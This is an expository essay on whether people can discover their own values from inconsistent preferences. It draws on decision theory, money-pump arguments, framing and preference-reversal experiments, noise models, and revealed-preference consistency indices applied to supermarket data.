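# Can people discover their own values from inconsistent and biologically influenced preferences?

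## What it would mean to discover one's own values

A smoker buys cigarettes on the way home, and that evening tells a friend that they want to quit. Each act expresses a preference, a ranking of one option above another, and the two rankings contradict each other. Anyone who wants to know what the smoker cares about, including the smoker, has to decide which ranking to believe.

Conflicts like this matter to several disciplines. Economists use preferences to predict what people will buy and to judge whether a policy makes them better off. Psychologists study how preferences form and change. Philosophers ask whether people's lives go well whenever they get what they prefer, or only when they also prefer the right things. These groups don't always mean the same thing by "preference", which explains some of their disagreements.

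The purchase shows a revealed preference, which an observer infers from what the smoker chose when other options were available. The remark to the friend is a stated preference, one that a person reports when asked. Neither has to match the smoker's reflective preference, the one they hold after considering information, reasons and their other preferences. The smoker may also have a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or act on, such as a wish not to want cigarettes. Philosophers often call this a "second-order preference", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of an addict who would prefer not to prefer smoking.

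A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and would use to judge their preferences. The smoker might value health, ten minutes outside with colleagues, or not being controlled by a habit. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) explain that people build specific preferences out of more basic values because nobody can know what they want in every possible situation.

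In the conference talk *Intrinsic Values*, Greenberg (2018) offers a test for distinguishing values from things that merely lead to them. One imagines a thing without any of its effects and asks whether one would still care about it. Money fails because most people would stop wanting it if hyperinflation left it unable to buy anything, while pleasure seems to pass. The test is easy to misapply. Someone who imagines a heap of gold coins, and remembers to rule out spending them, may still be picturing the gold statue of themselves they could make. Such mistakes can have serious consequences. Greenberg describes a person who goes into finance because they associate money with autonomy, and notices thirty years later that the job has taken their autonomy away.

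### Choice, craving and judgement

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, with no reference to mental states. The definition is appealing because purchases, unlike thoughts, leave records. It implies that the smoker prefers to smoke, and leaves little more to discuss. But a choice shows a preference only to an observer who knows what the options meant to the chooser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket but takes the apple when there is also an orange. If we consider only the fruit, she seems to prefer nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing. Her choices are consistent if she considers it rude to take the last piece. An observer also needs to know what the chooser believes. Someone who buys "light" cigarettes because they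 think they are harmless has revealed little about how they rank smoking against health.

A preference can also be a felt desire, such as the craving that draws the smoker's attention to the shop. People feel desires they never act on, as when a former smoker craves a cigarette on a long flight. Psychologists also distinguish wanting, the motivational pull of a reward, from liking, the pleasure it gives, because either can occur without the other.

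A preference can also be a judgement, as when the smoker thinks that quitting would be better on balance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists use the word this way. For them, a preference explains a choice, so it can't be the choice itself.

A smoker's judgement that they should quit doesn't seem to settle what they value, even though they have presumably thought about quitting, while the craving just arises. What people think they should value can differ from what they do value, and Greenberg suspects that many people reduce their several values to the one or two their social circle approves of. One example from the talk is the claim to have fun only to avoid burning out. A smoker who announces a wish to quit could likewise be stating a value because their doctor approves of it.

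There may even be less conflict than there appears. Many people would take one apple today over two tomorrow, but two apples in 51 days over one in 50. A smoker with similar preferences would rather smoke than abstain tonight, but would rather abstain on any evening next month. The purchase and the remark then both accurately reflect the smoker's preferences, but for different dates. The difficulty is that when each of next month's evenings arrives, the smoker will prefer to smoke that night too.

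### What consistency requires

Decision theory, the formal study of how preferences, beliefs and choices fit together, has no rule about whether cigarettes are worth wanting. Its standard version demands consistency, which it spells out in choice axioms, formal rules that choices may obey or violate. The ones that matter most for the smoker are these:

- Completeness: for any two options A and B, the person ranks A at least as high as B, or B at least as high as A. If both hold, the person is indifferent.
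- Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The same goes for "ranks at least as high as".
- Independence: if the person ranks B at least as high as A, then they rank "B with probability p, otherwise C" at least as high as "A with probability p, otherwise C", whatever C may be.

People satisfy completeness automatically if preferences are choices, because they always end up doing something. Completeness is very demanding if preferences are judgements, since someone may have no view on whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

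Independence seems plausible, but many sensible people violate it. In an example that goes back to the economist Maurice Allais, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. One option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. The other pays $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, $2,400 on tickets 35 to 100, and nothing on ticket 1. Many people take the certain $2,400. If tickets 35 to 100 instead pay nothing under either option, and the other payoffs stay the same, many of the same people switch to the gamble. The change affects both options equally, so according to independence it should not change anyone's choice. Theorists still disagree about whether these people are making a mistake or the axiom is wrong.

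A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. For a finite set of options, one exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Only the order of these numbers matters, so 1, 2, 300 works as well as 1, 2, 3. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries to measure strength of preference. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has a utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75. Anyone whose preferences satisfy the three axioms, plus a more technical one called continuity, has a utility function of this kind, and it is unique once the zero and the unit are fixed.

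Utility numbers summarise preferences but don't justify them. For example, a utility function can represent the preferences of a smoker who always ranks cigarettes first.

The usual argument for transitivity is that cyclic preferences can cost money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives an example set in 1955. A candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank lowers the pay only a little. But they prefer C to A, because the difference in pay between those two is large. The dean charges $20 a swap. The candidate pays to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A. They preferred each new contract to the one they gave up, but they end up with the original contract and $60 less.

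A candidate who foresaw the whole sequence could avoid this. Working backwards from the last swap, they would take C and then stop. Gustafsson therefore changes the offers. The candidate again starts with A, and the dean makes up to three offers, stopping when the candidate accepts one. The first offer is to keep A for a small fee, the second is to exchange A for B, and the third is to exchange A for C. If they reached the third offer, the candidate would take C. Knowing this, they would accept the second offer, since they prefer B to C. At the first offer, then, they are choosing between B and A minus the fee, and they pay the fee as long as it is small. They could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

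This is a decent reason to want to remove a cycle, though *There are no coherence theorems* disputes how far such arguments reach. But it doesn't help the candidate decide which preference to change. If they reverse the preference for C over A, the full professorship comes out on top. If they reverse A over B, the associate post does, and if they reverse B over C, the assistant post does. Each change makes the preferences consistent, but each gives a different answer to what this person wants from a job.

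### Found, formed or decided

Whether one of those repairs is the *right* one depends on what sort of thing a value is. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, a review of experiments on choice, opens with a joke that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them.

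On one view, people's values exist before anyone asks about them, so there is something to get right. People may report their values with some bias, as with a body temperature, or know them outright, as with the multiplication table. Greenberg, who holds a view of this kind, thinks that a person's intrinsic values are an empirical fact about their brain and that most people don't know all of theirs.

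Slovic agrees with the umpire who says that pitches are neither balls nor strikes until he calls them. A person forms a constructed preference while answering a question, rather than retrieving it from memory. Elicitation, which is any procedure for getting a person to show or state a preference, therefore helps produce the answer. Slovic accepts the practical consequence, which he had argued for with Robin Gregory and Sarah Lichtenstein: people who design surveys about the value of clean air or wetlands should see themselves as architects building a defensible statement of value, although they had been acting like archaeologists uncovering an existing one.

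The joke leaves out the possibility, which philosophers take seriously, that people decide some of their values. Robert Nozick thought that reasons have no preset weights, and that people assign the weights when they decide. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, argues that choices are hard because their options are on a par, so that they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. A ten-dollar raise would break a tie between two equally good jobs, but it would not settle the choice for someone torn between law and music. Chang holds that in such cases people can create reasons for themselves by an act of will. Philosophy Break's *Ruth Chang on Making Difficult Life Decisions* describes people who never do this as drifting, meaning that circumstances determine their choices.

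Forming a value is easily confused with deciding on one. A survey respondent who would pay a different amount for cleaner air depending on how the question is worded has not decided anything, and probably doesn't know that the wording mattered. By contrast, a smoker who resolves to be a person who doesn't smoke, and sticks to it, knows quite well that they are making a decision.

In practice, these views differ on what counts as getting one's values wrong. If the smoker's values already exist, the smoker can be mistaken about them, and better questions should bring the answer closer to the truth. If answering the questions forms the values, the answer can be hasty or ill-informed, but it can't be wrong about values that existed beforehand. If a decision settles them, the smoker goes wrong by breaking the commitment or never making one.

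Whether people can discover their preferences may vary from case to case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the gaps in people's preferences by how they might close. Some can close in only one way, which observation or introspection would reveal, and "discovery" is the right word for those. Others could close in any of several ways, and some do not close at all. It could well be that the smoker has a settled concern for their health that they haven't yet noticed, while there is no fact about how many years of life an evening cigarette is worth to them.

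### What "biologically hacked" can mean

A person may notice a strong preference in themselves and still wonder whether it is their own. The term "biologically hacked" loosely describes this worry and covers at least three situations.

In its broadest sense, "biologically influenced" means shaped by evolution. Natural selection shaped the human valuation system by its effects on reproduction, regardless of whether people would endorse the results. In this sense every preference is suspect, including both a smoker's craving and the same smoker's wish for a long life, so the label can't be used to identify which preferences are worth keeping.

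More narrowly, biological influence refers to the effects of the body's state. Eating varies with blood sugar, sexual behaviour varies with hormones, and much else changes with age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people can often resist these influences. The effects of drugs also belong in this group.

The sense of "hack" closest to the original meaning is exploitation, where someone designs a product to act on the valuation system for the designer's own ends. Cigarettes deliver nicotine very effectively, and the company profits from the craving whether or not the smoker is glad to have it. But even here, saying that someone has subverted a system implies a claim about what the system was properly for. That claim requires a normative assumption about what counts as a mistake or a real value, which can't be established from sales figures.

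Knowing where a preference came from can still weaken its influence. The philosopher Elijah Millgram imagines a car salesman who, to do his job well, makes himself like the useless accessories his brand sells. After he loses the job, the dealer offers him a car with all the accessories, and he turns the accessories down because he remembers how he came to like them. A smoker who learns how nicotine works may discount the craving for a similar reason. But this knowledge doesn't always have that effect, since most people can explain why humans like sugar and still like it.

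### Four tests of discovery

Whatever values are, people's reports of their values are poor evidence of those values if the reports change with unrelated things. This suggests four tests.

The first test is whether the person gives the same answer to the same question on another day. Greenberg recommends waiting until the next day before acting on a newly found value, in case something temporary, such as breakfast, influenced it. The interval should be short because people change over the years, and a different answer at sixty doesn't show that the answer at twenty was wrong. Consistency alone doesn't show that a person has found their values, since a thermometer can always read two degrees high and an addicted smoker may buy cigarettes every morning.

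The answer should also stay the same when only the description of the options changes. Slovic calls this description invariance, and violations of it are called framing effects.

Preferences must also stay the same whichever method is used to ask about them, a requirement called procedure invariance. Slovic compares this to weighing. A pan balance and a sliding scale put two objects in the same order, and if they didn't, nobody would trust either. Likewise, if a person has an underlying ranking of two options, choosing between them and putting a price on each should give the same ranking. If answers vary with the description or the procedure, no single utility function can represent them.

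The last test is reflection. The philosopher Richard Arneson describes a perfect version, in which a person deliberates thoroughly and calmly with all the relevant information and makes no errors of reasoning. Replacing actual preferences with these improved ones is called idealization. Real people can only learn some facts, hear some reasons, check their answer against their other preferences and answer again. Reflection is the test most likely to show that a craving for a well-designed cigarette isn't one of the smoker's values, since the craving easily passes the test of repetition. Its results are also the hardest to interpret, because a changed answer might mean that the smoker has corrected a mistake or talked themselves into something new. It helps to reflect from more than one starting point, such as the craving and the doctor's leaflet. Reaching the same answer both times is fair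 evidence that the smoker already held that value, while reaching different answers suggests that the reflection helped form them.

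## Laboratory experiments on framing and reversed choices

The best-known test of whether people's preferences stay the same when the wording changes is a question about an epidemic. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people. The students chose between two programmes. With Program A, "200 people will be saved". With Program B, there was a 1/3 probability of saving all 600 people and a 2/3 probability of saving nobody. Of the 152 students who read this version, 72% chose A.

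Another 155 students read the same story, but their options mentioned deaths. With Program C, "400 people will die". With Program D, there was a 1/3 probability that nobody would die and a 2/3 probability that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although it is the same program as A, described differently. Tversky and Kahneman compared the result to how either of two mountains can look taller, depending on where the viewer stands.

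Each student saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, we can work out the minimum share of students whose choice depended on the version they read. About 72% would pick the sure option when they read about lives saved, and 78% would pick the gamble when they read about deaths. These shares add up to 150%, so they must overlap by at least 50%, which means that at least half of the students would have answered differently if they had read the other version.

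Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risky options. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point that the wording can change, and each additional gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore seems more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the sure option, while losing 400 seems more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, which favours the gamble.

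They found similar effects with money, in a game that one participant in ten would play for real. Players had a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where they could have either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. They had to choose before the first stage, and 74% chose the $30. Multiplying the probabilities of the two stages gives a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. When a different group saw the options in that form, only 42% chose the $30.

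Sometimes one description of a choice is clearly better than another. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked the opposite combination, which is better whatever happens because it gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When the researchers did the addition for a new group of 86 people, everyone chose the better combination. These people presumably had a clear preference for more money, which the original description made hard to apply. No such arithmetic shows which version of the disease problem to trust, which is a problem for the rules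 economists have proposed for discarding framed choices.

### Large replications and a dispute about wording

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, included the disease problem in a set of thirteen effects that they tested on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, gave the same problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries in the spring of 2020. Both groups found the framing effect, with a size of 0.60 standard deviations in the earlier project and 0.69 during the pandemic, and it varied considerably between countries. The pandemic survey recruited its participants through social media, and nearly three-quarters of them were women, so the exact figure may not hold for whole populations.

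*COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* reports that 66.2% of respondents in the pandemic survey chose the sure option when it mentioned lives saved, and 36.5% when it mentioned deaths. The gap of about 30 percentage points is smaller than the 50 points in the original 1981 experiment, but it still implies that at least three people in ten would have answered differently if the wording had changed.

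A more serious objection is that the two versions may not mean the same thing. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean that *at least* 200 will survive, and "400 people will die" could likewise mean at least 400. On these readings A is better than C, and someone who chooses A in one version and D in the other is consistent. The psychologist David Mandel argued that this ambiguity produces much of the effect. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated Mandel's work and found that the effect persisted when the wording was precise.

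In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) dealt with the ambiguity by describing both halves of every outcome. The 1,697 American participants each answered four questions, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual incomplete descriptions, 23.8% chose the gamble when the question mentioned gains and 47.5% when it mentioned losses. With complete descriptions, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. Completing the descriptions therefore removed more than half of the effect, but a gap of about ten percentage points remained.

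DeKay also varied which half of each outcome the descriptions mentioned, and the share choosing the gamble ranged from 11.3% to 82.3%. The descriptions that produced those extremes leave a lot out, and people may have made reasonable guesses about the rest, so the ten-point gap is better evidence of sensitivity to wording alone. DeKay's best-fitting explanation is that failing to save 400 people sounds less bad than saving nobody, even when the numbers are stated.

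### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Preferences should also stay the same when the method of asking changes. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest prize, and the other a lower chance of a larger prize. In three experiments, participants chose between the bets and later priced each one separately. People who had chosen the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

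Lichtenstein and Slovic also left a transcript of an interview with a student who did this. His two bets were:

- Bet A: an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points, and a 25/36 chance of losing 150.
- Bet B: a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points, and a 1/36 chance of losing 100.

The bets are worth almost the same on average. Bet A pays (11 × 1,600 − 25 × 150) / 36, or about 385 points, and bet B pays (35 × 400 − 1 × 100) / 36, or about 386. The student chose B all three times he was offered the choice. He also priced each bet three times, at 400 points every time for B and at 500, 650 and 550 for A.

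If his prices reflect what each bet is worth to him, his preferences form a cycle. He prefers B to A, A to 450 points, and 450 points to B. Someone could sell him A for 500 points, let him exchange it for B, and buy B back for 400. He would then have no bet and 100 fewer points. He might agree to all three trades, or he might take back one of his answers once he saw that together they would lose him points.

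He gave the same ranking every time he chose and the opposite ranking every time he named prices, so repeating the questions didn't expose the conflict.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought the two tasks lead people to process the same information differently. They suggested that someone pricing a bet starts with the amount to win and adjusts downwards for the bet's other features. The student would have started at 1,600 for A and 400 for B, and if he didn't come down far enough from 1,600, he would price A higher. Choosing between bets has no natural starting point, so the prize matters less. They added that one needn't call this behaviour irrational, although it conflicts with expected utility theory as a description of what people do.

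In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments designed to rule out several ordinary explanations that many economists would have preferred, including that participants had too little money at stake to think carefully. The reversals persisted. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found them outside student samples, among the patrons of a Las Vegas casino, even with bets that lose money on average.

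### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

If people price a bet by adjusting from its prize, they might also adjust from a number unrelated to what they are pricing. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested this in an experiment published in 2003. They showed 55 business students six products, including wines, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Some of the students would actually have to buy a product.

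The fifth of the students with the highest numbers offered an average of about $56 for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered about $16, even though social security numbers have nothing to do with keyboards. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for a lesser one. In another experiment, the same researchers asked people how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. People who had first considered a higher payment asked for more, but both groups wanted more for longer noises.

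The researchers called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". An arbitrary number sets the general level of a person's prices, and the person then keeps their other prices consistent with that level. An economist who saw only one student's offers would find them orderly and could fit a utility function to them without noticing that a different social security number would have produced a different function.

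Later attempts to repeat these results found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that anchors had little effect on prices for ordinary goods and lotteries. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller effect, which they couldn't distinguish from chance. Klein and colleagues also included an anchoring task in their project, but it concerned facts such as the height of Mount Everest. People can be wrong about such facts in a way that they might not be wrong about what a keyboard is worth to them, so that task can't settle how much anchors affect prices.

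It therefore seems unlikely that random numbers routinely triple what people will pay. The finding that people rank products sensibly is less surprising and probably more dependable. Many people don't know exactly what a trackball is worth to them in dollars, but they can still tell they would rather have a keyboard.

### Constructed preferences or noisy answers

Slovic and others took preference reversals as evidence that people construct their preferences while answering, so that different questions can lead them to different answers. In 2007 Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed query theory, which describes one way this could happen. According to the theory, people value something by asking themselves a series of questions, which they answer from memory. The order matters because the first reasons that come to mind make it harder to recall opposing ones. Someone deciding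 whether to sell a mug they own thinks first of reasons to keep it, while someone choosing between a mug and money thinks first of reasons to take the money. This would help to explain why owners usually demand much more for a mug than other people would give up to get one. The researchers could make this difference disappear by changing the order in which people considered the reasons.

The other reading is that people have stable preferences but make errors when they report them, just as a bathroom scale can give two different readings a minute apart for someone whose weight hasn't changed. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, worked out what this reading predicts. In their model, each person values a given lottery at one exact amount of money, and a random error shifts this amount up or down each time they answer a question.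 The errors average zero, but they can be larger in one task than in the other.

Suppose a lottery is worth $13 to someone, so they slightly prefer $14 to the lottery. Assume their errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $1.90 when they choose between the two and $8 when they name a price for the lottery. They will choose the $14 about 70% of the time, because they take the lottery only when they overvalue it by more than $1. But they will price the lottery below $14 only about 55% of the time, because $1 is small compared with their usual pricing error. An experimenter would find that they favor the $14 more often when choosing than when pricing, even though their underlying preference is stable.

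If such errors are as likely to be too high as too low, they can move both percentages towards 50% but not past it. A person who favoured the safe option 70% of the time when choosing and 45% of the time when valuing the options would not fit the model.

The example also requires valuations to be noisier than choices, but O'Donoghue and colleagues' own estimates suggest that choices were roughly twice as variable in their data. A person with noisier choices and a stable preference for the safe option would favour it less often by choice than by valuation. Noisier choices can still produce the classic pattern when most people prefer the lottery, because errors then lead more of them to choose the safe option. One would expect this when the amount on offer is below the group's average valuation, as it was in about 70% of the observations in the newer data that O'Donoghue and colleagues used.

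### What 747 experiments show

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied their model to 323 experiments from earlier literature and 424 from two recent studies in which the same people made choices and stated valuations. They first confirmed the usual finding that more people favour the safe option when choosing than when giving valuations, which held in 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the newer ones.

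Whether this counts against stable preferences depends on assumptions about the errors and how people differ. The table gives the share of experiments in which O'Donoghue and colleagues could statistically reject stable preferences under three sets of assumptions.

| Assumptions | Results that count against stable preferences | Earlier experiments | Newer experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices and valuations have identical errors | Any difference between the two percentages | 67% | 55% |
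| Errors are symmetric and unrelated to preferences, and preferences are spread symmetrically | One percentage above 50% and the other below | 20% | 12% |
| Errors are symmetric | A difference of more than 50 percentage points | 3% | 0% |

Most researchers had implicitly used the test in the top row, which assumes that choosing and pricing produce identical errors, but it is hard to see why they would. The main result, that 80 to 90% of the experiments are compatible with stable preferences, comes from the middle row.

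This result is much weaker than it sounds. The test in the middle row accepts half of all possible pairs of percentages, so many experiments would pass it even if preferences were unstable. If we assume only that errors average zero, and allow them to be lopsided, any pair of percentages is compatible with stable preferences, so the percentages alone could not rule them out.

The newer experiments allow stricter tests because they link each person's choices to their valuations. O'Donoghue and colleagues looked at 3,280 cases in which the amount on offer was close to the person's own stated value for the lottery. When someone states a value below the group's average, part of the reason is probably an error, so their true value is likely to be somewhat higher than they said. A model that allows for such errors therefore predicts that they will choose the amount on offer less than half the time,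 but they chose it 55.1% of the time. When the amount was above the average, the model correctly predicted that people would choose it more than half the time.

They then sorted the newer experiments into 84 groupings. The experiments in a grouping all used the same lottery and valuation task but offered different amounts, and each grouping had 815 participants on average. Assuming that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, the researchers estimated average preferences separately for choices and for valuations. The two averages should be equal if preferences are stable. The researchers rejected equality in 77% of the groupings with one estimation method and in 82% with the other.

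So the hypothesis of stable preferences mostly passes the crude tests but mostly fails the sharper ones. The failures don't match the traditional account, in which people are more cautious when they choose between options than when they value them. Choices were more cautious than valuations in 54% of groupings by one estimation method and 48% by the other. The direction depended on the problem. When people compared a sure amount with a lottery, they tended to be more cautious in their choices if the lottery had two outcomes and in their valuations if it had three. Comparisons between two lotteries with two outcomes each showed no consistent direction.

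These rejections don't prove that people constructed their preferences. The extra assumptions could be wrong, and at least one looks doubtful because the valuations in the data aren't symmetric around their average. Each person could also have one stable preference that the two tasks distort in different directions. O'Donoghue and colleagues assume that errors cancel out over many answers, but they note that other economists have developed theories in which the errors don't.

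Under the same assumptions, a person's underlying preferences in choices and in valuations were also correlated, with a minimum correlation of between 0.31 and 0.42 for the middle half of the groupings. People who are more cautious than others in one task therefore tend to be more cautious in the other. It seems most likely that people bring a general attitude to risk into the laboratory, rather than a complete ranking of bets, and that the task helps determine their exact answers.

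### Values that shift within an hour

Both readings usually treat a preference as fixed for the length of an experiment, or as something people build anew for each question. A food experiment suggests a third possibility. Thirty people stated how much they would pay, from $0 to $3, for each of 60 snacks. They then made 210 choices between pairs of snacks, knowing they would get to eat one of the snacks they chose. They chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time.

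Neuroscientists who reanalysed these data found that random error didn't fully explain the mismatch. Sixty of the pairs appeared twice, and people were more likely to repeat their choice when the two occasions were close together. If each option had a fixed value and errors were independent, the time between the two choices shouldn't matter.

The researchers then tried raising the value of the chosen snack after each choice and lowering the value of the rejected one by the same amount. An adjustment of about $0.18 fitted best on average, which is considerable on a $3 scale. The adjusted values predicted choices better than the stated prices did, and better explained decision times and activity in a brain region associated with value. They found similar results in data from other laboratories.

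If someone gives two snacks the same price and then chooses the crisps, the choice may have changed their preference, or it may only have revealed that they liked crisps more all along. To check this, the researchers applied their rule to the choices in reverse order. If the values had been fixed, the order shouldn't have mattered, but the rule worked better in the order in which people made the choices.

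They couldn't tell whether the values changed after each decision or while people were making it. They favour the idea that a person's state of mind outlasts a single choice. Someone who sees some crisps and notices that they want something salty will probably still want it two minutes later. If something similar happens with bets, it would be a problem for the sharper tests of O'Donoghue and colleagues, which assume that a person's errors in choices and valuations are independent of each other.

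These people may have wanted to enjoy their snack throughout and only changed their minds about which one they would enjoy, so it would be a stretch to say that their values changed, in the sense of what they care about for its own sake. But a person who tries to learn what they want by watching their own choices should know that some of the pattern comes from choices they made a few minutes earlier.

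### What the bets leave open

The bets in a reversal experiment are often nearly equal in value, as the student's were. This helps to detect small effects of the method, but it also means that someone with otherwise quite firm preferences can show a reversal. The student who couldn't settle on an order for two bets worth about 385 points each would hardly have hesitated between 400 points and 100. The size of the difference also mattered in O'Donoghue and colleagues' data, where people were more likely to choose the amount on offer the further it rose above the average valuation.

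The bets are also about money, which most people want for the sake of other things. A reversal suggests that someone has no settled rate for trading a better chance for a bigger prize. We learn very little from it about whether they care about their friends or would give up a well-paid job to see more of them.

The disease problem is about something more important, but here too the experiment varies less than it seems to. Both versions appeal to a wish that fewer people die, and the results give no reason to think that anyone lacked this wish under either wording. The wording changed people's willingness to gamble with lives to fulfil it. This fits the view of Fischhoff and colleagues that people build specific preferences out of more basic values, but the experiment didn't try to change the basic value, so it can't show that the value is stable.

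Framing may also affect weightier preferences. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among physicians and university faculty, who presumably had more practice in thinking about such problems. An important decision can also be a close one, as when someone is torn between law and music, and incidental wording could then decide it. Researchers can reduce noise by asking someone about the same bet many times and averaging the answers, but few people choose a career often enough for this to work.

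We also can't assume that someone who is easily swayed in a questionnaire acts differently elsewhere. Rachev and colleagues asked their participants whether they had done everything they could to reduce the spread of the coronavirus. The answers had no detectable relation to whether people chose the safe programme in the disease problem, or to how much the wording affected them. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single question about a different kind of decision, though both questions concerned an epidemic, one imaginary and one that the participants were living through.

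## Repeated measurements of purchases and moral judgements

Supermarket sales records show what people buy with their own money over many months, without a researcher asking them anything. But shoppers rarely face the same choice twice, because prices and budgets change, so economists need a way to tell whether purchases made at different prices are consistent.

Suppose someone spends $10 a week on fruit. In the first week apples cost $1 each and pears cost $2, and they buy two apples and four pears. In the second week apples cost $2 and pears cost $1, and they buy four apples and two pears. At the first week's prices, the second basket would have cost 4 × $1 + 2 × $2 = $8. They could have bought it and had $2 left for more fruit, so they seem to prefer the first basket. At the second week's prices, the first basket would have cost 2 × $2 + 4 × $1 = $8, so by the same reasoning they seem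 to prefer the second.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out conflicts like this one. A person reveals a preference for basket A over basket B if they buy A when they could have afforded B, or if a chain of such purchases leads from A to B. GARP requires that someone who has revealed a preference for A over B never buys B when A would have cost less. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Hal Varian, but according to *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024), Sydney Afriat had introduced an equivalent condition in 1967.

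Economists care about this condition because of Afriat's theorem, which states that a list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous utility function that gives larger baskets higher numbers makes every purchase the best one the person could afford. An economist can therefore check whether any such function fits a person's purchases without guessing its form, and none fits the fruit buyer's.

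### Measuring the size of a conflict

Many people violate GARP at least once, so it helps to measure how serious their violations are. The most common measure is the critical cost efficiency index, according to *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024). It relaxes the test by counting a purchase as evidence that the person preferred it to another basket only if that basket would have cost at most a fraction *e* of what the person spent. The index is the highest *e* at which no violations remain, or strictly the supremum, as *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) defines it.

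With *e* = 0.9, the fruit buyer's threshold is $9. Each rejected basket cost $8, so the conflict remains. With *e* = 0.8, the threshold is $8. Neither rejected basket costs less than that, so the buyer could be indifferent between the baskets, and the conflict disappears. The conflict returns for any higher *e*, so the index is 0.8. A perfectly consistent buyer would score 1.

Economists have also proposed other indices, which give the fruit buyer these scores:

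| Index | What it measures | Fruit buyer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Critical cost efficiency | How far budgets must shrink before all conflicts disappear | 0.8 |
| Houtman-Maks | The largest share of purchases that are consistent with each other | 0.5 |
| Money pump | The share of spending a trader could extract by buying each basket when it is cheap and selling it to the person when it is dear | 0.2 |
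| Minimum cost | The cheapest set of revealed preferences to discard, as a share of spending | 0.1 |

A buyer can get a low score without being confused. The axiom assumes that their preferences stayed the same, but a friend who loves pears may have been staying with them in the first week. A high score can also be weak evidence of consistent preferences. If someone's income rises while prices stay the same, they can afford everything they could before, and their old and new purchases can't conflict. Researchers therefore compare people's scores with those of simulated shoppers who choose at random.

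### The same people in a shop and an experiment

In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) investigated whether people who are consistent in one setting are also consistent in another. From a southern Chinese supermarket chain's records, they selected 6,144 customers who had bought both meat and vegetables every month for two years. They treated each month's purchases as a single choice of how much of each food to buy at that month's prices.

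Of these customers, 1,055 also made 22 investment choices. In each one, they divided 100 tokens between two accounts with different exchange rates. They knew that only one account would pay out and that both were equally likely to be chosen. Their average efficiency score was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. Random choices rarely produced scores above 0.9 in either setting, so both tests could detect inconsistency.

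But Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between customers' scores in the supermarket and their scores in the experiment with any of the four indices.

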